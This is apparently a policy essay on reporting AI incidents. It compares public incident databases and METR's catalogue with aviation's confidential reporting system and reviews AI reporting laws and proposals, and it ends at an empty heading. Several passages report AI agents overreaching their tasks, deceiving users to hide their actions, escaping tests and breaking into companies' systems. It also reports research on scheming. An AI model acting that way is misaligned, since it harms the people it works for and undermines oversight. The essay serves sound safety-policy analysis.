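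Suppose people give AI agents 1 billion tasks in one year, and the press reports 100 incidents. The next year, they give agents 5 billion tasks, and the press reports 200 incidents. Reported incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen 60%, from 100 to 40 per billion tasks. Someone deciding whether to use an agent should look at the rate, while a court or hospital that deals with the victims has to plan for twice as many.

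Even this rate is only as accurate as the reporting. If journalists found half of all incidents in the first year but only a quarter in the second, the true number rose from 200 to 800, and the true rate fell by only 20%, from 200 to 160 per billion tasks.

Choosing the denominator for an accident rate is also hard. Miles work fairly well for self-driving cars, but a request for a recipe and a night of unsupervised work on a company's servers could each count as one task. If millions of people start asking for recipes, the overall rate will fall even if agents on company servers become more dangerous. Developers should therefore publish separate figures for different kinds of use. For agents, hours of unsupervised work would be a reasonable start. The public databases have no such figures, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present the databases' counts as safety rates.

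### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also search for cases. They group all reports of the same event under one number. By mid-November 2026, the numbers had reached 1828. Editors added about 36 incidents a month from February to April, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton, and 49 a month from May to July. They then assigned about 60 new numbers a month up to mid-November.

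Part of this apparent surge in harm reflects where the editors looked. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around the country's election, then searched back through the local news for cases the international press had missed. This research was useful, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI does more harm in Kosovo than elsewhere.

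Yearly totals have similar problems, because editors keep finding older cases and the figures for past years keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, wrote that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. TechRound (2026) counted 346 for 2025, 179 of which involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people).

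The incidents also vary widely in size. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. The database counts each crash as one incident, the same as the Taiwanese fraud, with its 20,000 alleged victims.

The guide acknowledges that the database probably contains too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and too few that happened inside private organisations or harmed marginalised groups. A company can therefore have a long list of incidents because it is famous, has many products or attracts more lawsuits. The database is much better for finding examples of a particular failure than for comparing companies.

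### The OECD monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mainly on software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then writes a summary and decides whether the event is an incident, a hazard or neither.

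In mid-September 2026, the OECD website showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD total is not very stable, since the site also showed about 17,048 at around the same time.

The monitor's total includes hazards, a label its AI system applies broadly, so the larger figure does not mean that it has found ten times as much harm. It classed news about the funding and expansion of Anduril, an American weapons company, as a hazard because, according to the OECD site, autonomous weapons could injure people. The monitor also labelled a story about job losses an incident, while describing the information as "unverified and anonymous". A human editor might well have rejected both stories.

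The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a different method for cases before November 2024, so a jump in the long-term trend around that date could come from the change in method.

The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. These shares reflect what journalists write about, so the share for incidents would fall if newspapers printed twice as many stories about AI companies' profits, even if no one were safer.

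### METR's catalogue of disobedient agents

Neither database is a good source on what agents do inside AI companies, where there are usually no journalists. METR had better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. A case can qualify even if no one was harmed, so the catalogue includes many near misses that the other definitions leave out. By contrast, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an agent incident by the harm it causes. They too argue that existing reports lack details needed to explain what went wrong, such as the user's instructions.

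By June 2026, METR had collected 44 incidents. It scored each for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Twenty-five involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who checked its work more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

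The catalogue is less useful for measuring how common such behaviour is. Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own tests, where METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and kept only the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and participating companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the cases more realistic but does not make them representative.

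Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Counting cases by company would make Anthropic look worst partly because it had published the most. If customers or regulators punished Anthropic for its higher count, other companies would learn to publish less.

METR used four broad tiers of severity, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the incidents within each tier, including seven that involved Opus 4.7 itself. There is no evidence that it favoured itself, but METR could easily have checked the scores against those of a model from another developer.

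METR also depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn from the February to March assessment without the public knowing, and they could redact private information. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) instead searched public sources for cases of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer or users do not share. This approach does not depend on a company's permission, but it can find only cases that somebody noticed and made public. METR's finding that no agent had erased the evidence has the same problem, because an agent that succeeded in erasing it would probably never have entered the catalogue.

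## How confidential reporting works in aviation

Many reports of aviation failures come from the people who made the mistake, often when few others know about it. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others describe what went wrong without risking punishment for most honest errors. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system has received more than 2.3 million reports.

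### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport. All 92 people aboard died, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*.

The NTSB found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the United crew reported the ambiguous chart to a new programme inside their company. United warned its other pilots, and the FAA also heard about it, but there was no established way to pass such a warning quickly to other airlines.

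The FAA launched a national reporting scheme in the spring of 1975, and most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes their reasons. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA had collected reports of near collisions. It withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year, and so few people kept reporting that it abandoned that earlier scheme. Aviation groups also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it.

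The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA already had researchers studying human error and had no power to punish anyone. NASA opened the system on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding, and the number of reports rose roughly tenfold.

At first, a single report gave everyone involved in an event immunity from punishment. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the immunity, arguing that it protected people even when others had seen them break the rules. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that one airline had abused the system by handing out blank forms and telling its pilots to file whenever they might have come close to a violation, though a safety researcher would want pilots to file those reports.

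Defenders of the system replied that only about 3% of reports concerned matters the FAA might punish. A congressman who examined the blocked cases found that about 28% had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. The two sides compromised by keeping the immunity, but it now protects only the person who files the report, and the FAA can finish its investigation.

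### One report, from filing to alert

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina comments on a proposed reporting scheme for AI and describes a mistake he made while flying near the restricted airspace around a major airport in California. A controller told him to "remain clear" of the airspace, but another radio call blocked part of the message, and he understood that he was cleared to enter. He clipped a corner of the airspace, and nothing else happened. He reported the mistake to NASA because the same confusion could have worse results another time.

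NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to such a report. The pilot fills in a form, usually online. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes the event. Two analysts read the form within five working days. Most analysts are current or former pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look for hazards that need a quick warning and combine reports of the same event. A report from the controller, for example, would join Accascina's in one record. They also decide which reports deserve a full analysis. NASA keeps only a broad classification of the others.

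An analyst may phone the reporter. In a case like this one, the analyst might ask exactly which words the pilot heard, whether he repeated them back, and how busy the frequency was. The answers could show whether the problem was one pilot's inattention or an overcrowded radio channel. In 1979, according to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. Analysts can make these calls because the system is confidential rather than anonymous, so NASA knows for a while who the reporter is.

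The analysts then remove anything that could identify the people involved. They return the strip to the pilot, who keeps it as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. After a check for errors, the record enters a public database, where anyone can search for other misheard clearances.

If a report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, but it cannot order the repair. One blocked radio call probably would not lead to an alert, but several in the same place might. In 2023, NASA alerted Los Angeles International Airport to a problem with its taxiway markings. The airport replied that it would enlarge and move a painted X on some closed pavement so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use.

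Many more people can learn from a report through *CALLBACK*, NASA's monthly bulletin, which prints extracts from reports on a common theme. One issue, *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), describes a pilot who strayed into controlled airspace near Monterey after calling the controllers at least four times without an answer. According to the same issue, NASA received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts in June 2026, or about one alert for every 340 reports.

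The system is cheap. NASA's *Supporting Statement* projects up to about 126,000 aviation reports a year and a processing cost of about $3 million, or roughly $24 per report.

### The terms of the immunity

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives reporters two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided that four conditions hold:

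- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
- The FAA has not found, in any enforcement case, that the person broke its rules in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

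The FAA can still formally record that the person broke a rule. Separate terms apply to air traffic controllers in the FAA's own reporting programme.

In Accascina's case, controllers could have seen his aircraft on radar and told the FAA, which might have opened a case without seeing his report. He could then have produced the returned strip to avoid a penalty. If the FAA had recorded a violation, he could not have used the waiver again for five years. The five-year rule counts violations the FAA has found, not reports to NASA, so filing often does not count against a pilot.

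The last condition used to be stricter. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, an inspector's call often came several weeks after a flight. A pilot who first learned of a mistake from that call had already missed the deadline, although many officials granted the waiver anyway. The FAA made this leniency official in 2011.

NASA does not protect people who report an accident or a crime. It forwards those reports, with the name attached, to the FAA and either the NTSB or the Justice Department. Excluding accidents loses little information, since investigators will examine a crash whether or not the pilot writes to NASA. Excluding deliberate violations from the waiver loses more. A crew that skips a checklist because the flight is late has broken the rule on purpose. It can still report in confidence but has less reason to, even though safety researchers would want to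 know how often this happens.

### What the reports cannot show

NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, so the June figure was 36% higher. There are more flights in summer, and airlines may have forwarded more of their own reports, so the increase doesn't show that flying became more dangerous. Differences between groups are just as hard to interpret. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 5,792 of the June reports and mechanics filed 289, but these counts are weak evidence of which group makes more mistakes, because pilots have long known about the system and have licences to protect.

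Reports to NASA are voluntary, and NASA does not check whether they are accurate. The NASA paper *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. A fall in reports could be a bad sign if it happened because staff had become afraid to report.

A few reports can be enough to establish that a hazard exists. Eisenbraun describes a pilot whom controllers guided at 3,500 feet near Las Vegas on a dark night. He had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA told it about them. Nobody needed to know how often this happened, because the terrain made the danger obvious.

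### Adding recorded flight data

Airlines can find out how common a problem is from data that aircraft record automatically on every flight. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programmes, an airline's computers search these recordings for events such as a descent that was too steep or a landing that was too fast. The airline knows how many flights it operated, so it can calculate how often each event occurs.

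A flight recording can show that a crew descended too fast, but it does not explain why. To find out why, airlines have Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), in which staff report to their own company under an agreement that usually includes the FAA and their union. Staff get some protection from punishment, as they do when they report to NASA. According to Air Facts Journal, more than 500 organisations have such agreements. If recordings show steep descents at one airport, pilots' reports might reveal that controllers keep aircraft too high for too long.

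The FAA also runs ASIAS, a programme that pools safety data from many airlines. PRISM's *SafetyWire May 2026* (2026) describes an ASIAS study of circling approaches, in which a pilot lines up with one runway and then flies around to land on another. The study found unstable approaches, rapid descents, heavy workload and crews who lost track of their situation. A computer can find a rapid descent in recorded data, but a pilot usually has to report that the workload was too high.

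According to NASA's paper, pilots may be less frank when they report to their own airline, and the airline may suppress findings that embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits. If the airline keeps the reports to itself, other airlines also learn nothing from them, as happened in 1974. Many airlines now avoid this by passing copies to NASA, which expected about 107,100 of its 126,000 reports a year to arrive that way.

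Even combined data may not be enough to establish a trend. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which covers business aviation, concludes that its reports are good for finding where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

Fatal airline accidents are far rarer than they were in 1974, but reporting is only one of many possible reasons. The crash of Flight 514 led to several changes at about the same time. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, says that the crash led to compulsory ground proximity warnings, which greatly reduced the number of aircraft flown into terrain by mistake. An AOPA article credits today's much better record to these warnings and to changes in how pilots and controllers talk to each other. Engines, navigation and training also improved.

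Comparing countries might help a little, since Britain started a similar reporting system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. But it would probably not settle the question, because fatal crashes are rare and safer aircraft spread around the world over the same years.

The best evidence is therefore of individual repairs, such as the one at Las Vegas. NASA credits ASRS with considerable influence on a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. Somebody might have found these problems without ASRS. In 1979, the FAA's regional directors all said that the system had told them nothing significant that they did not already know. They had an interest in saying so, because their agency was trying to weaken the immunity. But a committee that strongly supported the system also admitted that the system had not yet caused significant changes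 in how aviation was organised.

NASA wrote in 1996 that ASRS had saved lives "without any doubt", but its 2026 history calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Fixing thousands of hazards very likely prevented some crashes, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

Collecting warnings also does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Michigan Public (2025) reported the NTSB's finding that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other 15,214 times there between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases, or about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

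Several reporting systems had recorded thousands of close encounters. According to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the FAA mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. Managers had also often discouraged staff from filing reports, because reports made their facility look bad. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to regularly review the available data among the causes of the crash. Nearly two years later, some of the dangers remained, according to a National Academies study described in Daleo's *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (2026).

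### Do near misses have the same causes as accidents?

Reporting near misses is useful only if they resemble the accidents people want to prevent. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and claimed in 1931 that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. People have drawn two different conclusions from this. One is that minor and serious events have the same causes. The other is that their numbers stay in proportion, so a company with fewer minor events will also have fewer deaths.

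The claim about proportions is doubtful. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Ryan (2026) reports in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* that total incursions in the United States fell slightly in 2025, while the most serious ones rose by 44%. An airport manager who watched only the total would have seen an improvement, although serious incursions are few enough that chance could explain part of the rise.

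The claim about causes has better support. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested it in a 2004 study of British railways, comparing near misses with events that caused damage and events that caused injury or death. Only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency. Flight 514 and the United flight before it match even more closely, because both crews misunderstood the same approach.

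The first 737 MAX crash also followed a near miss. The day before, another crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. Their written report left out some of the most important symptoms, and the airline put the aircraft back into service.

Some accidents happen without earlier near misses of the same kind. In 2015, a Germanwings pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, and reports about misheard clearances could not have warned of that. Near misses therefore reveal some causes of accidents very well but others not at all, so a low count of them is poor evidence of safety.

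### What the system depends on

People have to trust whoever receives the reports. The FAA's 1975 scheme also promised not to punish reporters, but it attracted few reports until NASA took over. Reports probably increased mainly because NASA was now receiving them, although the FAA also won the support of pilots' and controllers' organisations around then. NASA has kept reporters' trust since, and as of 2021 the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

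Reporters also need something to gain. Reporting to the FAA's near-collision scheme collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity. The Aviation Safety Reporting System survived when the FAA narrowed its immunity in 1979, and it grew from about 400 reports a month early on to 2,568 in March 1996. A limited waiver therefore seems to be enough, but it is valuable only to people who think they might otherwise get caught. A reader commenting on Accascina's article noted that controllers can see an aircraft on radar without any report, whereas the public often learns of an AI company's failures only if the company discloses them.

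Someone who understands the work must read the reports. A pilot would recognise that a blocked radio call caused Accascina's error, which a clerk could count as just another airspace violation. The readers also need to look for patterns across many reports, which the FAA failed to do in Washington. Scattered records make this harder. NTSB's *Safety Data and SMS Presentation* (2026) lists six reporting systems run by different organisations, and says that estimates of the number of close encounters near the airport conflicted.

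Finally, reporters need to see that their reports lead to something. The evidence for this condition is weaker because nobody has tested what happens when feedback stops, but it is easy to see why someone would stop reporting. In the August 2026 *CALLBACK*, a controller describes a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet about to land at Teterboro, near New York. The controller begs for a change to the airspace and writes that colleagues "have been screaming about this for years". NASA can publish the plea and alert the FAA, but only the FAA can change the airspace.

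## Reporting systems for AI: compulsory, voluntary and mixed

Several groups have proposed a voluntary reporting system for AI, similar to NASA's for aviation. Legislators have mostly chosen instead to require developers to report serious harm to a government office. There is a good case for having both, because a voluntary system can collect reports of small mistakes that no law would list, and a compulsory one can get reports from companies that would prefer to stay silent.

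### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes reporting systems in terms of seven design choices, illustrated here with NASA's system and California's SB 53.

| Choice | Options | NASA's system | SB 53 |
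|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others, to a company, government or third party | Individual aviation workers, to an agency that cannot punish them | Frontier developers and the public, to the state's emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
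| How far the danger went | From a hazard to a near miss to actual harm | Anything short of an accident | Almost only actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then deleted | Known to the state, exempt from public-records requests |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, a public database and a bulletin | State review and a yearly summary |

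The choice of goal limits the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They suggest running a separate system for each goal. In the nine industries, regulators usually run the compulsory systems, and agencies that cannot punish usually run those meant for learning. A regulator may also be reluctant to collect reports that make its own work look bad.

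A law that requires reports only from model developers will miss many failures, because people often report problems to someone else. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, people with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A patient harmed by the triage assistant would likewise complain to the hospital, and the company that trained the underlying model might never hear about it.

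Vague rules give companies an excuse not to report. Some American states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies did not report these thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. SB 53 gives developers a similar excuse, because they must report a model's deception only if it shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

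### What happened in other industries

The nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning like the one that never reached TWA Flight 514. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor urged colleagues to warn other plants, but no warning went out. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck, and part of the reactor core melted.

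The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plants share such lessons privately. Separately, the federal regulator requires plants to report emergencies within an hour and many lesser events within four or eight hours, and it publishes these reports.

Reporting has worked much less well in medicine. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the missed cases, staff had not thought the event was reportable. Fear also discourages reporting. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports.

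By contrast, one study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. A pilot can hardly overlook a large bird hitting an engine, and nobody will blame the pilot for it. Many AI failures are more like the hospital cases. An engineer who sees an agent use the wrong password may consider it an ordinary bug, so AI companies need lists of reportable events as well as protection for people who report them.

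American railways tried to copy aviation directly, and NASA runs a confidential reporting system for them too. Its reputation was evidently not enough to persuade most employers, since only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in 2023, the largest freight railways promised to join, but then argued with unions and the regulator about when they could still discipline workers who reported.

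Some evidence from cybersecurity suggests that compulsory reporting can work. According to one study, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. But the federal rules are disorganized. Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 agencies, some of them duplicates.

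### What the law requires

AI developers already face several overlapping duties.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for most listed uses) | The provider | A national authority | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing routinely |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | The developer | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". The code of practice sets 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. | Nothing routinely |
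| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

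The European deadlines are for a first report, which can be incomplete. Under the code, a developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The American laws also let developers amend their reports. This is sensible, because officials need an early warning and engineers need time to find the cause.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's 72-hour reporting deadline is much stricter than California's, but the definition of a reportable incident matters more. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials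 said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report. OpenAI did notify the EU, whose code explicitly covers cyberattacks that involve a developer's model.

The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost the same as California's, so the break-in would probably not have triggered the 72-hour reporting deadline either. Both states should widen their definitions before addressing deadlines. GovAI recommends that compulsory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

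Both states also require the largest developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, but the summaries too are confidential.

The public will learn very little about incidents under either law. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law (Counsel Stack). Legislators and the governor may receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. If the state has received only two or three reports, it will be hard to write a summary that is both informative and anonymous.

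The penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under these laws if they don't. The maximum fine for a first violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

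### Proposals for voluntary and mixed systems

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes combining three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could voluntarily report others, and members of the public could report anything they noticed. The federal government would set the minimum contents of every report, and individual agencies could add their own questions.

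In the earlier heart attack example, the hospital might have to report the four-hour delay. A nurse elsewhere could volunteer that she had caught the same error before it harmed anyone, and the man's daughter could report what she saw in the waiting room. If all three reports used the same categories, together they would show that the problem was not confined to one hospital. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had produced gaps and data that researchers could not compare. The two main public databases of AI incidents had the same problem, because each classified harm in its own way.

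California and New York use parts of this approach. Their laws require developers to report incidents and allow members of the public to report them too, but officials don't have to read the public's reports. California also encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models, but gives them little incentive to do it.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, which may become a better public channel. Anyone can file a single report about a flaw, and the system sends it to everyone who needs to see it. This helps because people often report a flaw to only one company when it affects many. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations received reports.

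*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, calls for Congress to create a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes standards but does not enforce them, so its role would be roughly the same as NASA's in aviation reporting. The hub would accept reports of both actual harm and plausible dangers, and reporters could reveal their identity only to its staff. The proposal estimates that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, three to eight times what NASA expects to spend on processing aviation reports.

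The hub's best feature is that it could offer earlier or fuller access to its data to companies that submit reports and let it share redacted versions. A developer might well agree to this to learn how a rival's agent had escaped from a test, although the company with the most to hide would still have the least reason to join. NIST is also less insulated from politics than the proposal suggests, because it houses CAISI, which the Trump administration renamed and redirected in 2025.

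Some researchers think voluntary reporting is not enough for the worst dangers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a compulsory system for models already in use, and puts frontier AI in the same class as nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), frontier developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In late 2025 it was unclear how they were using it.

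### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed voluntary proposal came after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real companies in the summer of 2026. On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group started by the chipmaker Nvidia, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. The foundation, which supports open-source software, hosts the discussion.

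Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report. The list includes certain near misses, as well as cases where an AI system accesses someone else's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or continues to probe a real target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Members could not avoid reporting by saying they had thought the target was simulated, an excuse that would have covered some of the summer's incidents.

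After an incident, a member would have to:

- notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there is a credible exposure of their data;
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate;
- provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Members would also keep the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and the permissions it had. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend fixes, including tests or detection rules that other companies could run. These are good rules, and the list of reportable events is more useful than the definitions in the American laws.

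The comparison SAFE's supporters make with NASA is less accurate. An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's system and that the software around an agent can serve as its flight recorder. But NASA's system relies on what people write and say, and it leaves accidents to investigators, who use flight recorders. SAFE would combine the two jobs. It would also collect reports mainly from organisations, whereas NASA collects them from individuals, who often know about a mistake before their managers do.

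In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a draft open for comment. The alliance had more than 120 member organisations when it published the draft, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known incidents, were not among them. Without these two companies, SAFE would receive reports of such failures mostly from the victims.

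### What a pilot can lose and an engineer cannot

Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary systems suit AI, partly because competing developers may be unwilling to share information and because AI failures can involve many more industries. Individual reporters also have less to gain from immunity. Pilots who report an honest mistake to NASA may avoid having their licence suspended, but AI engineers have no licence, and there are few rules that a regulator could punish them for breaking.

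The best reply is that engineers have other things to lose, including their jobs, their shares and future work in a small industry. In 2024 journalists revealed that former OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never enforced them, but staff at any company could reasonably wonder what they would lose by filing a report. Protection would be valuable to them if it stopped employers from punishing them for reporting.

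In aviation, agreements that usually involve a union protect staff who report to their own airline. AI companies have almost no unions, so a law would have to give their staff the same protection.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who sees an agent using a stolen password may not qualify. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the EU, general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August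 2026.

Whistleblower laws are designed for people who accuse their employer, but many of the best aviation safety reports NASA receives come from people describing their own mistakes. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet needs to know that admitting it promptly will not get them fired. A law could forbid employers to punish honest mistakes that staff report to a designated body within, say, ten days. It could exclude deliberate violations, as aviation does.

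Companies want protection too, and SAFE offers them no formal safe harbor. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and people wanted to share, because cybersecurity firms are used to exchanging information about threats. But those firms usually share information about outside attackers, and they may be less willing to describe what their own agents did to someone else.

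GovAI recommends trying out safe harbors. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* adds another possible incentive, a deposit that developers get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. A reader of Accascina's CircleID article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes. Lawmakers might accept a narrow form of immunity. The FAA's waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, and people hurt by a pilot's mistake can still sue. A state could likewise waive its fine for an inadvertent breach that a developer reports quickly, without limiting victims' claims. But the waiver would be worth little if fines were as low as California's.

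### Who receives the reports

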